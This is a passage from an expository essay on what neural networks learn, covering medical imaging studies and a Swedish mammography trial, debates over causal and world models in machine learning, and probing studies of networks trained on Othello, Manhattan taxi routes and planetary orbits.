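Autor described machine learning as inferring the rules that people tacitly follow, but some networks have learned to make distinctions for which people had no rules, even tacit ones. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (2018), Ryan Poplin and colleagues trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients and tested them on two further groups. Given a photograph from a man and one from a woman, the network could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Eye specialists had not known that such photographs revealed a patient's sex. The network could learn this distinction because the correct answers came from patients' records rather than from what specialists could see.

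People have since worked out part of what the networks were using. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Parsa Delavari and colleagues trained a network to tell men's eyes from women's and looked at which parts of the images affected its answers. This led them to 14 hypotheses about how the eyes differ, five of which held up on two new sets of photographs. For example, the blood vessels in men's retinas were longer in total and had more branches. The team then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had never had a reason to look for them. The ophthalmologists had started out guessing no better than chance, and they improved considerably.

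A similar result with X-rays is harder to interpret. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Judy Gichoya and colleagues, 2022) reports that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, with scores between 0.91 and 0.99 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Radiologists could not do this. Differences in body size and disease, which the researchers suspected the networks were relying on, predicted race only slightly better than chance. The networks still did well on images filtered so heavily that people could hardly make out any anatomy.

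Race is a social category, so the networks must have been using features correlated with it, and these need not be in the body. In 2024 William Lotter found that the way hospitals take and process X-rays accounts for part of the networks' ability to predict race. Changing an image's contrast or field of view shifted their predictions. A network that uses such differences has learned something about hospitals as well as patients, and it may do worse at a hospital that takes or processes X-rays differently.

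### Mammograms in Sweden

The best evidence that learned distinctions are useful in practice comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this arrangement or screening supported by a commercial AI system, which its developers had trained and tested on more than 200,000 scans, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. The system scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

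The main question was how many women would have an *interval cancer*, a cancer that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) give the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
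| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial aimed to show that AI support would lead to no more than 20% more interval cancers than the usual arrangement. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a margin of error from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly succeeded. AusDoc's headline is too strong, because a difference of 82 cancers against 93 could easily be chance.

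The improvement in sensitivity is more convincing, but it needs explaining. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published figures imply that radiologists with AI found about 338 of 420 cancers, and those without it about 262 of 355. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a matching 29% increase in detection. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm.

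The trial showed that a network could select mammograms for a second reader well enough to cut the reading work by 44% without any apparent loss. Radiologists still read every mammogram, so the trial did not compare a network's knowledge with a radiologist's.

Another Swedish trial suggests that networks can also pick up signs that radiologists miss. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes how researchers used software to identify 1,315 women who were at high risk although their mammograms had seemed normal. They gave some of these women an MRI scan and compared them with the rest. The scans reduced interval cancers by 19.4 per 1,000 women, so the rate among women who had no scan must have been at least that high, which is about eleven times the rate in MASAI's comparison group. The comparison is rough because the two trials followed women for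 different lengths of time, but that difference can't explain such a large gap. The software was evidently detecting something in images that radiologists had judged normal, perhaps the same kind of sign that gives some radiologists a hunch after half a second.

### Whether the networks rely on shortcuts

A sceptic can say that all these networks may be relying on shortcuts, as the horse classifier did with the watermark. A *shortcut* is a surface pattern that gives right answers in training but fails when conditions change. A network that uses one can still score highly on pictures from the same source as its training data, which is why the retinal and X-ray results looked equally impressive at first.

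Later work found the same differences in blood vessels in new sets of photographs, and ophthalmologists who learned about them could use them, so the differences are real features of the eye. A network that relies on the settings of an X-ray machine to identify race is using a shortcut, at least partly, because those settings are not features of the patient. The objection that networks learn shortcuts therefore applies to some networks but not others, and researchers have to check each one.

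The women in MASAI were new to the system, and many of the interval cancers were found through symptoms rather than images. A system that had learned only some quirk of its training scans would have been poor at identifying which mammograms needed a second reader. The MASAI system might still depend on something common to Swedish clinics. Trials elsewhere will help test this, and The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that a British trial has begun recruiting and will invite nearly 700,000 women.

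People would fail a test of perception that allowed no shortcuts. They see the inside of a hollow mask as a normal face, but nobody concludes that they don't know what faces look like. Perceptual knowledge should be judged by how wide a range of conditions its clues work in, and people have usually learned from a far wider range than a network trained only on mammograms.

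## The view that data alone are not enough

If a network trained only on mammograms has learned from too narrow a range of conditions, the obvious remedy is to give it more data. Supporters of the data-only approach hold that a general learner with enough data needs no built-in knowledge of its subject. They often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) argued that throughout 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation had beaten methods that build in what people know.

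The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give computers a human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In the 1970s, statistical speech recognition methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton thinks built-in knowledge helps at first and pleases the researcher, but later gets in the way, as computation becomes cheaper and general methods make better use of it. He concludes that researchers should not build ideas about space, objects or other agents into a machine, only methods for discovering such things.

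The essay is more about computation than data. A Go program can produce its own examples because the rules determine who has won, but more computation cannot produce X-rays of patients who have not been scanned.

Critics of the data-only approach make four different complaints. Some argue that watching the world can't reveal what causes what. Others say a learner must start with some structure. Some think today's models learn from the wrong kind of data, and others think researchers are throwing away theories people already have.

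### Two lamps

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed much of the mathematics of cause and effect. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels. Questions of *association* concern what one observation indicates about another, such as whether a customer who buys toothpaste is likely to buy floss. Questions of *intervention* concern what would happen if somebody changed something, for instance by doubling a price. *Counterfactual* questions concern what would have happened if somebody had acted differently, such as whether a headache would have gone away without the aspirin. Pearl holds that answering a question requires information from its own level or a higher one. If so, no amount of passive observation can settle questions about interventions.

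Imagine two lamps on a panel, X and Y. Each is on half the time, and they match 80% of the time.

| | Y on | Y off |
|---|---|---|
| X on | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| X off | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Perhaps X comes on at random and the wiring makes Y copy it 80% of the time. Then both are on with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, as in the table. But all four numbers would be the same if Y came on at random and X copied it. Filming the panel for longer would make the numbers more precise, but it wouldn't show whether X copies Y or Y copies X.

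Now suppose someone switches X on by hand. If X drives Y, then Y is on with probability 0.8. If Y drives X, the switch does not affect Y, which is on with probability 0.5. Pearl writes P(Y=1 | X=1) for the probability that Y is on when someone *sees* X on, and P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) for the probability when someone *turns* X on. The first is 0.8 in both cases, but the second depends on whether X drives Y or Y drives X. Inferring the direction from observations is an inverse problem, like inferring a three-dimensional scene from a flat image.

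An assumption can supply information that is missing from the data. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are mildly ill and half severely ill, and doctors give a drug to 20% of the mild cases and 80% of the severe ones.

| | Recover with the drug | Recover without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 90% | 80% |
| Severely ill | 50% | 40% |
| All patients, as observed | 58% | 72% |
| All patients, if doctors treated everyone or no one | 70% | 60% |

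The drug helps both groups, but the totals make it look harmful because most patients who take it are severely ill. Pearl's formula corrects for this by weighting each group's recovery rate by the group's share of all patients, so the recovery rate if everyone took the drug is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%. The formula works only if severity is the only thing that affects both who gets the drug and who recovers, and these figures cannot confirm or refute that assumption.

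Pearl thinks the same problem explains why machines fail when conditions change. The classifier that recognised horses by a watermark had learned a real association. Adding the watermark to a picture of a car does not make it a picture of a horse, but the classifier could not have learned this from the statistics of its training pictures.

### Learning from other people's experiments

A learner can sometimes learn from watching someone else do the switching. Suppose the film of the lamps includes a week in which somebody kept turning X on, so that it was on 90% of the time. If X drives Y, Y was on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time that week, but if Y drives X, Y was on half the time, as usual. A viewer who knows which lamp the person touched can therefore tell which lamp drives the other. Videos of people pushing, dropping and switching things on contain many such episodes.

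Text contains direct reports of experimental results, as with John Snow and the water pump, and Pearl has accepted that this weakens his argument. When Mackenzie (2023) asked him about ChatGPT and GPT-4 in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Pearl said he had overlooked the possibility that training text would itself contain causal information. He had given ChatGPT a puzzle in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner on a captain's signal, and asked what would have happened if the first had not fired. After some prompting, ChatGPT answered that the second soldier's shot would still have killed the prisoner. Pearl nevertheless denied that ChatGPT had a causal model. He expected that anyone who gave it a problem about inoculations with the same structure would have to start prompting all over again.

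Some writers still rely on Pearl's original position. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) draws on his views to argue that language models cannot learn causal relations. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places learning from labelled or unlabelled data at the level of association. That position is right for a network that receives only observations, but Pearl no longer thinks it holds for text.

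Some current models can also experiment. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Precup (2026) used a "blicket detector", a machine that responds when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. Sometimes one blicket was enough, and sometimes the machine needed a combination, a rule that adults usually find hard to work out by watching. Adults and language models could both choose what to test, which helped the adults a good deal. Some of the best models came close to human accuracy, although they often explored less efficiently. The result is evidence against the idea that models can only repeat causal facts they have read, though psychologists have written a lot about blicket detectors and the models may have read some of it. It doesn't refute the argument about the lamps, because these models were intervening.

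### What a robust agent must have learned

Pearl's argument leaves open whether a network could cope with change without learning about causes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its surroundings, whatever its design or training.

The lamps illustrate how the proof works. An agent that cannot see the panel has to bet on whether Y is on. Somebody tells it that they will turn X on with probability *p* and otherwise force Y off. If X drives Y, then Y will be on with probability 0.8*p*, so the agent should bet that Y is on once *p* passes 0.625. If Y drives X, the probability is only 0.5*p*, so the agent never does better by betting that Y is on. Anyone who sees where a perfect bettor switches can therefore work out the wiring. A switch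 at 0.625 shows that X drives Y, and that turning X on lights Y with probability 0.5 ÷ 0.625 = 0.8. Richens and Everitt generalise this method to many connected variables, including ones the agent never observes. The agent need not be able to state anything about the wiring, since its bets contain the information.

Their theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not alter the parts of the environment that determine how well it does. A diagnosis, for example, does not change the disease.
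- The best decision depends on how probable the various states of the environment are.
- The agent copes with every *local* change to every relevant variable, meaning a change that does not depend on the other variables, and with random mixtures of such changes.
- The task is not one of the rare, finely balanced cases in which some variable never affects the best decision.

The agent may be told which change has taken place. This makes its task easier, so an agent that copes without being told must know at least as much. If an agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the model recoverable from them is slightly inaccurate and may lack some weak causal links.

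Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already had some treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI would need the same knowledge.

The theorem does not show that any particular training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt accept that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined. A network trained only on observations of the lamps working normally could not reliably win the bet, even if it had learned all four probabilities exactly. So the theorem counts against the view that learned systems can never grasp causes, but it also strengthens Pearl's original argument, because it shows that the limit on what observation reveals also limits how robust a learner can be.

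### Structure before learning

A learner might also need some structure before it sees any data. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake and colleagues argued that machines should begin, as children seem to, with some grasp of physical objects and other people's minds, and should learn by building causal models out of reusable parts. One of their examples was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player hops between ice floes to build an igloo. A DeepMind network scored less than a tenth as much as a person, though it had played for about 924 hours and the person for about two. A person can also switch at once to a new aim, such as getting the lowest possible score, whereas the network would have needed retraining.

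The gap in playing time between humans and machines is no longer a good argument on its own. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero outscored human players on average across 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each. It had no built-in concept of an object.

Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist at Harvard, has a more detailed theory, called *core knowledge*, that humans are born with several separate systems for representing things such as objects, agents, number and space. The object system represents each object as a connected whole that moves along an unbroken path and affects other objects only by touching them. Spelke bases the theory on experiments with infants and young animals. If she is right, nobody has to learn this background understanding, and it is tacit, since a baby cannot state any of it.

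Even if people begin with core knowledge, machines may not have to. Pearl, who thinks people are born with a template for causal models, compares machine learning to the natural selection that gave eagles their eyesight over millions of years. Someone who agrees with Sutton could say that core knowledge came from a long evolutionary search, and that a computer can search too. But a network that starts without that knowledge may need far more experience than any child gets.

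In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Francesco Locatello and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for starting with some structure. Suppose pictures of a disc vary independently in size and brightness. Many researchers had hoped that a network could learn from unlabelled pictures to represent size with one number and brightness with another. The paper's theorem rules this out unless the network has an *inductive bias*, meaning anything in its design that makes it prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. For any set of independent factors, infinitely many ways of mixing them account for exactly the same pictures.

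A simple case is easy to check. Let *s* be the disc's size and *b* its brightness, each measured in standard deviations from the average and following the usual bell curve. Now define two other numbers:

*u* = (*s* + *b*) ÷ √2 and *v* = (*s* − *b*) ÷ √2

These are also independent and follow the same bell curve, so a network could describe every picture by *u* and *v* just as well. Suppose the size stays at 1 while the brightness falls from 1 to −1. Only *b* changes in the first description, while in the second *u* falls from 1.41 to 0 and *v* rises from 0 to 1.41. No collection of separate pictures, however large, gives a reason to prefer one description over the other. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 networks and found that random starting weights and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

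The theorem still allows networks to learn what is in a scene. A network that uses *u* and *v* loses no information, since it can recover the size as (*u* + *v*) ÷ √2. But the theorem rules out any guarantee that the network will represent size and brightness separately. Representing them separately could make it easier to adapt when only the lighting changes.

Every real network has some inductive bias. Sutton acknowledged that modern vision networks use *convolution*, which applies the same small set of weights to every part of an image, so what the network learns about edges in one corner also works in the others. This is a built-in assumption about space, although a very general one. Vision transformers, a design from 2020, drop most of this assumption and do as well as convolutional networks if they train on enough images, so data can partly replace structure.

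Order in time can also help. If a cloud passes while a camera is filming the disc, only one number changes in the first description but two change in the second, so a learner that prefers simple changes has a reason to choose the first. In 2020, Locatello and colleagues proved that pairs of images can be enough if the learner knows how many factors differ between them, even if it doesn't know which ones.

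### Text, video and experience

Yann LeCun, who built the convolutional neural network in the late 1980s, thinks machines should learn mostly from data, but not from text. He left Meta to found AMI, which builds world models. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reports his claim that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. LeCun often supports this with a rough calculation. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain perhaps two million bytes a second, for a total of about 10¹⁴ bytes. Thirty trillion tokens of text, at three bytes each, contain about the same amount of data, but nobody could read that much in thousands of lifetimes.

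The calculation counts bytes, which do not measure how much there is to learn. One second of a child's view of a wall is nearly the same as the next, whereas few sentences repeat the one before. LeCun can reply that this repetition is useful, because a network can learn to predict one part of its input from another only if the parts are related. But that reply makes the argument depend on what the child sees rather than on the number of bytes.

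*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes LeCun's 2022 proposal that a world model should fill in missing information about the present and predict what might follow from imagined actions. To train one, LeCun suggested a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One part of the network turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers, another does the same for the hidden part, and a third predicts the second list from the first. Because the network never has to predict individual pixels, it can leave out details such as the flutter of each leaf. Its designers must also prevent it from turning every video into the same list, since it could then predict perfectly without learning anything about the videos. Researchers test such models by showing them possible and impossible events.

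Fei-Fei Li, the founder of World Labs, makes a similar case. According to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), she wrote that language models learn the statistical structure of text, while world models learn that of space and time, including how light falls on a surface and how a garden looks from an angle that no camera has captured. LeCun defines a world model as something that enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions", which requires more than learning statistical structure. A network could learn from passive video how gardens usually look, which is on Pearl's level of association, but predicting the consequences of an action belongs to his level of intervention.

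Both arguments are strongest against models that learn only from text. Many current models also train on images and video, and some common criticisms are based on older systems. Zidan and colleagues, for example, use GPT-4 and o1 to illustrate the limits of language models.

Sutton objects to language models for a different reason, although some people cite his essay in their defence. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, Patel suggested that a model must build a world model to imitate so much text. Sutton answered that it learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. He argued that such a model has no goal in the world and gets no feedback that would make one reply right and another wrong. Language models use massive computation, but they also use a vast amount of human knowledge. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake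 them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

Patel thought imitation could give a model a sensible starting point for learning by trial and error. He pointed out that models trained in this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics was a special case, since working out the consequences of assumptions is unlike learning how the physical world behaves. He also denied that children learn mainly by imitation. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on Arctic seal hunting, which has so many steps that no one could reason it out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but regarded such copying as a small addition to what people share with squirrels.

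Some evidence on perception supports Sutton. Adams and colleagues found that people revised their assumption about the direction of light when they discovered that they had just misperceived something, which is much like making a prediction and getting it wrong. But Polanyi's radiology students learned by having things pointed out to them, and it is hard to see how they could have learned to read X-rays by trial and error alone. Such skills may have played only a small part in the history of animals, but they make up much of what people mean by tacit knowledge.

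### When success requires a world model

A system can have a world model even if its designers did not give it one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict the effects of its actions.

The proof extracts these predictions from the agent's choices. For example, suppose a robot faces a stiff door that opens on 80% of pushes. Someone tells it to press one of two buttons and then push the door ten times. Pressing the left button means it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times, and pressing the right one means it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times. When *k* is 7, a capable robot presses the right button, because the chance of more than seven openings is 68%. When *k* is 8, it presses the left, because the chance of at most eight is 62%.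 An observer who sees the robot switch between 7 and 8 can conclude that the door opens about 80% of the time, without examining the robot's insides.

Let *P* be the true probability that an action leads to a given result, *n* the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in a row, and δ its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

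√[2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

For the door, with δ at 0.1, the error is at most 0.19 when *n* is 11, 0.06 when *n* is 101 and 0.02 when *n* is 1,001. The formula gives no limit when *n* is 1, and Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that chooses its next action only for the immediate result needs no world model. A network that labels one mammogram at a time pursues no multi-step goals, so the theorem gives no reason to think it has a world model.

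The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all fully visible to the agent, and rules that never change. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, which is not true of a kitchen, where a broken glass stays broken. In a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues still recovered accurate models, on average, from agents that failed completely at some goals. Accuracy improved as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

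Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. The original proof covered only agents that always make the same choice in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended it to agents that choose partly at random and cannot see everything, and showed that agents need to master far fewer goals than the original proof required. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) required only good average performance. It also proved that an agent with a partial view must have a memory that distinguishes between pasts that lead to different futures.

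However, a world model of this kind need not contain everything Pearl asks for. Richens and colleagues point out that achieving goals in a fixed environment takes less causal knowledge than adapting to a changed one. An agent might predict two lamps perfectly without learning which controls the other. Nayebi proved that even exact knowledge of what every action does leaves counterfactual questions open. Suppose half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half of them and stop the other half from recovering. An experiment would give the same figures either way, but a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it only if the drug does nothing.

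These proofs also concern only what an agent does. An enormous list of correct choices would contain the same information as a compact model of the door. By Evans and Davies's standard, someone would still have to look inside the agent for a structure that produces the choices. Richens and colleagues accept that they have not shown how the agent uses its world model, or what it knows in any deeper sense. But their theorem suggests that part of the argument between Patel and Sutton could be settled by testing how reliably language models achieve long, unfamiliar goals in the physical world.

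### Throwing away theories

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, made a more practical complaint in Communications of the ACM in 2021, objecting that researchers were making machines learn from examples even when people could state the rules. For instance, researchers had trained a system on billions of examples to solve Rubik's Cube, although they could have given it the puzzle's simple rules. Kambhampati had also heard of companies turning their own written procedures into data so that a network could learn the procedures from the data. He compared this to a new employee who refuses to read the company's procedures and insists on working everything out by watching colleagues.

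Kambhampati thought the habit was dangerous as well as wasteful. A commercially approved system for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, was easily misled by the marks surgeons draw on skin beside harmless moles. A person could have told a colleague to ignore the ink, but there was no obvious way to give the network that instruction. He argued that people could usually put knowledge into such systems only through their architecture or specially made examples, and that people would find it hard to question a machine's decision if they shared no concepts with the machine.

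Language models have since removed part of this problem, because anyone can give them a rule in plain words. They do not always follow it, and it may conflict with something they learned from text. Software that applies explicit rules can also check a network's output, as Lean does with each step of a proof. Neither remedy helps much when the knowledge is perceptual. A doctor can tell a system to ignore ink on the skin, but the system must still distinguish ink from a mole, and nobody can write down everything it needs to do that.

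## Do trained models represent the world or only surface patterns?

To find out whether a trained network contains a model of the world or only memorised patterns, researchers have to look inside it or give it tests that it couldn't pass by memorisation alone. They have mostly used networks trained on small worlds, such as a board game or a street map, because they know exactly what a correct model of these would contain.

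### Reading a network's activity and changing it

For each input, every layer of a network produces a list of numbers, called its *activations*. In *probing*, researchers record these lists for many inputs and train a small separate program, the *probe*, to predict some property from them. Suppose a network receives a walker's directions, such as "north, north, east", and researchers want to know whether it tracks how far north the walker has gone. If a probe can predict this from the activations for walks it wasn't trained on, the activations contain that information. A *linear* probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so it can find only information that the network encodes in a simple way. A nonlinear probe is itself a small network and can also find information encoded in more complex ways.

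A successful probe doesn't prove that the model has worked out where the walker is. The directions determine the walker's location, so a powerful enough probe could calculate it even if the model only records the directions. To guard against this, researchers also probe a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. But even a trained network might contain information without using it, just as a person's accent may reveal where they grew up without affecting what they decide to say.

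*Intervention* tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers pause the network's calculation, change the activations so that the probe gives a different position for the walker, and let the calculation continue. If the output changes to match the new position, the network was relying on the activations they changed.

### The Othello network

The best-known use of both methods is in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), where Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network on the game of Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may change colour many times in a game, so a list of past moves does not directly show what is on the board.

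The network was trained only on such lists, from 20 million games of random legal moves. Each square was a separate "word", and nothing indicated that there was a board or which squares were next to each other. After training, the move the network rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games could not explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible, from the training data.

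Linear probes misidentified whether a square was black, white or empty at least 20% of the time, not much better than the 27% error rate for a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer of the trained network, but about 25% of the time on the random network. The probes' own computation therefore does not alone explain their accuracy on the trained network.

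Li and colleagues then edited the activations to change the probe's reading of one square, for instance from white to black, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. In 1,000 positions from possible games, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position, whereas its predictions from before the change would have averaged 2.68. In another 1,000 positions, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. These positions could never arise in a legal game, so no list of patterns from past games could have covered them.

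Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probes had failed. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. If a number in the network is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", a black disc gives 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, so no fixed weight on that number can pick out black discs. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" found the board easily. Li and colleagues had probed for black and white discs, and wrongly concluded from the failure that the network had no simple record of the board.

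By Evans and Davies's standard, this is good evidence of tacit knowledge of the board. The network has an internal state that tracks the board and produces its moves, and it cannot state anything about either.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Othello suits a network trained on random games because they include almost every kind of position. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a task closer to everyday experience. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions between real taxi pick-up and drop-off points in Manhattan. The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from slightly varied shortest routes, and a third from random wandering.

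All three seemed to have learned the map. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and 97% of the routes produced by the first network were the shortest possible. But Vafa and colleagues point out that a system can nearly always make legal moves even if it has learned nothing. In a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 discs high, played until the board is full, a program that picks columns at random will almost always make a legal move, because columns are rarely full.

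They therefore devised two harder tests. The first compares two routes that arrive at the same intersection with the same destination still ahead. Any continuation that is legal after one route is legal after the other, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. This test is close to checking for what Davies meant by causal systematicity, since a single mechanism for an intersection should work however the taxi got there. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the networks scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50. The second test checks whether the network accepts different continuations after routes that end in different places. Only the network trained on random wandering did well on this test.

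Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that this network's routes implied, using real streets wherever they could. The map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. When they inserted random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate, the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. Detours also reduced the share of valid routes the networks produced. Replacing about 1% of turns with random legal ones cut the shortest-route network's share from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% cut it to 8%. The wandering network still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of its turns were replaced at random, but only 51% of the time when three-quarters were replaced by the legal turns to which it gave the lowest probability.

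Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map", but this now looks wrong for the wandering network. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a nearly complete map inside it. They averaged the network's activations at each intersection to get a pattern representing that intersection, and could then identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also "teleported" the taxi by subtracting the pattern for its actual intersection and adding the pattern for another intersection, one turn from the destination. In 200 trials, the network then chose the correct turn for the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they added the pattern for a random intersection and 0% when they changed nothing.

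The network also represents the direction of the destination, separately from the map. When Beckmann and colleagues fixed this "compass" to point north or south, the taxi went that way. When they removed it, the turns stayed legal but the taxi rarely reached distant destinations.

Beckmann and colleagues think the network has a good map but fails because it misidentifies its current intersection. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, so a weak signal for the right one can activate a wrong one. This tends to happen when the taxi has made many turns and is still far from its destination, a situation that makes up 0.1% of the network's training but 5.4% of the test used to draw the impossible map. Intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns, so many of these mistakes do no harm. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct intersection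 after every turn, the share of rides without illegal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success on detours rose only from 63% to 72%, so either this repair was crude or misidentifying intersections is not the network's only problem.

The defence does not cover the network trained on shortest routes. The first three rows of this table come from Vafa and colleagues, and the last two come from Beckmann and colleagues.

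| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random wandering |
|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Treating routes to the same place alike (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Valid routes with about one random turn in ten | 8% | 100% |
| Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | 13% | 99.6% |
| Street connections recovered by a probe | 24% | 89% |

The two networks differ in size and in how much data they had, so the kind of route may not explain the whole difference in performance. But a third network, as large as the one trained on wandering routes but trained on slightly varied shortest routes, did about as badly as the first. A network seems to learn the city's layout from wandering routes, but only how to produce efficient routes from efficient ones. Vafa and colleagues had found something similar in Othello, where a network trained on championship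 games did much worse on their tests than one trained on random games.

### Planets without gravity

A network may have a good internal model and still be unable to use it for anything new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by giving trained networks a little data about a new task and studying how they generalised from it. The researchers first trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

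They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A network that already relied on this law should have needed only a few examples, but this network's predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted the predictions, they found a different one for each of five sets of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. The same search found Newton's law when they applied it to a system that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

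The Othello networks also did poorly on this kind of test. Vafa and colleagues trained them further on labels that depended only on the board, to see whether they would treat two games alike if both led to the same board. A network of the type Li and colleagues used scored 0.70 out of 1, and one with no previous Othello training scored 0.71. When networks had to reproduce the whole board, they often made errors that left the legal moves unchanged. This is compatible with the intervention by Li and colleagues, which showed that the network's representation of the board guides its choice of moves. But that representation may be useful for little else, like the "belief" of Evans's rat, which only made it avoid a food.

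Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with gravity partly to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to teach it to recover from small errors.

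This improved its predictions, but what it represented depended on how many past positions it could see. Over a short time step, a planet's motion follows roughly this rule:

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

To predict a planet's next position from only two earlier ones, a network has to compute the acceleration, which depends on the force. Linear probes recovered the force from such a network with an R² of about 0.999. A network given 100 positions could instead fit an ellipse to the planet's path and continue along it. Probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse from this network with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. The network given 100 positions also made better predictions, because noise affects an ellipse fitted to many positions less than it affects a calculation from two.

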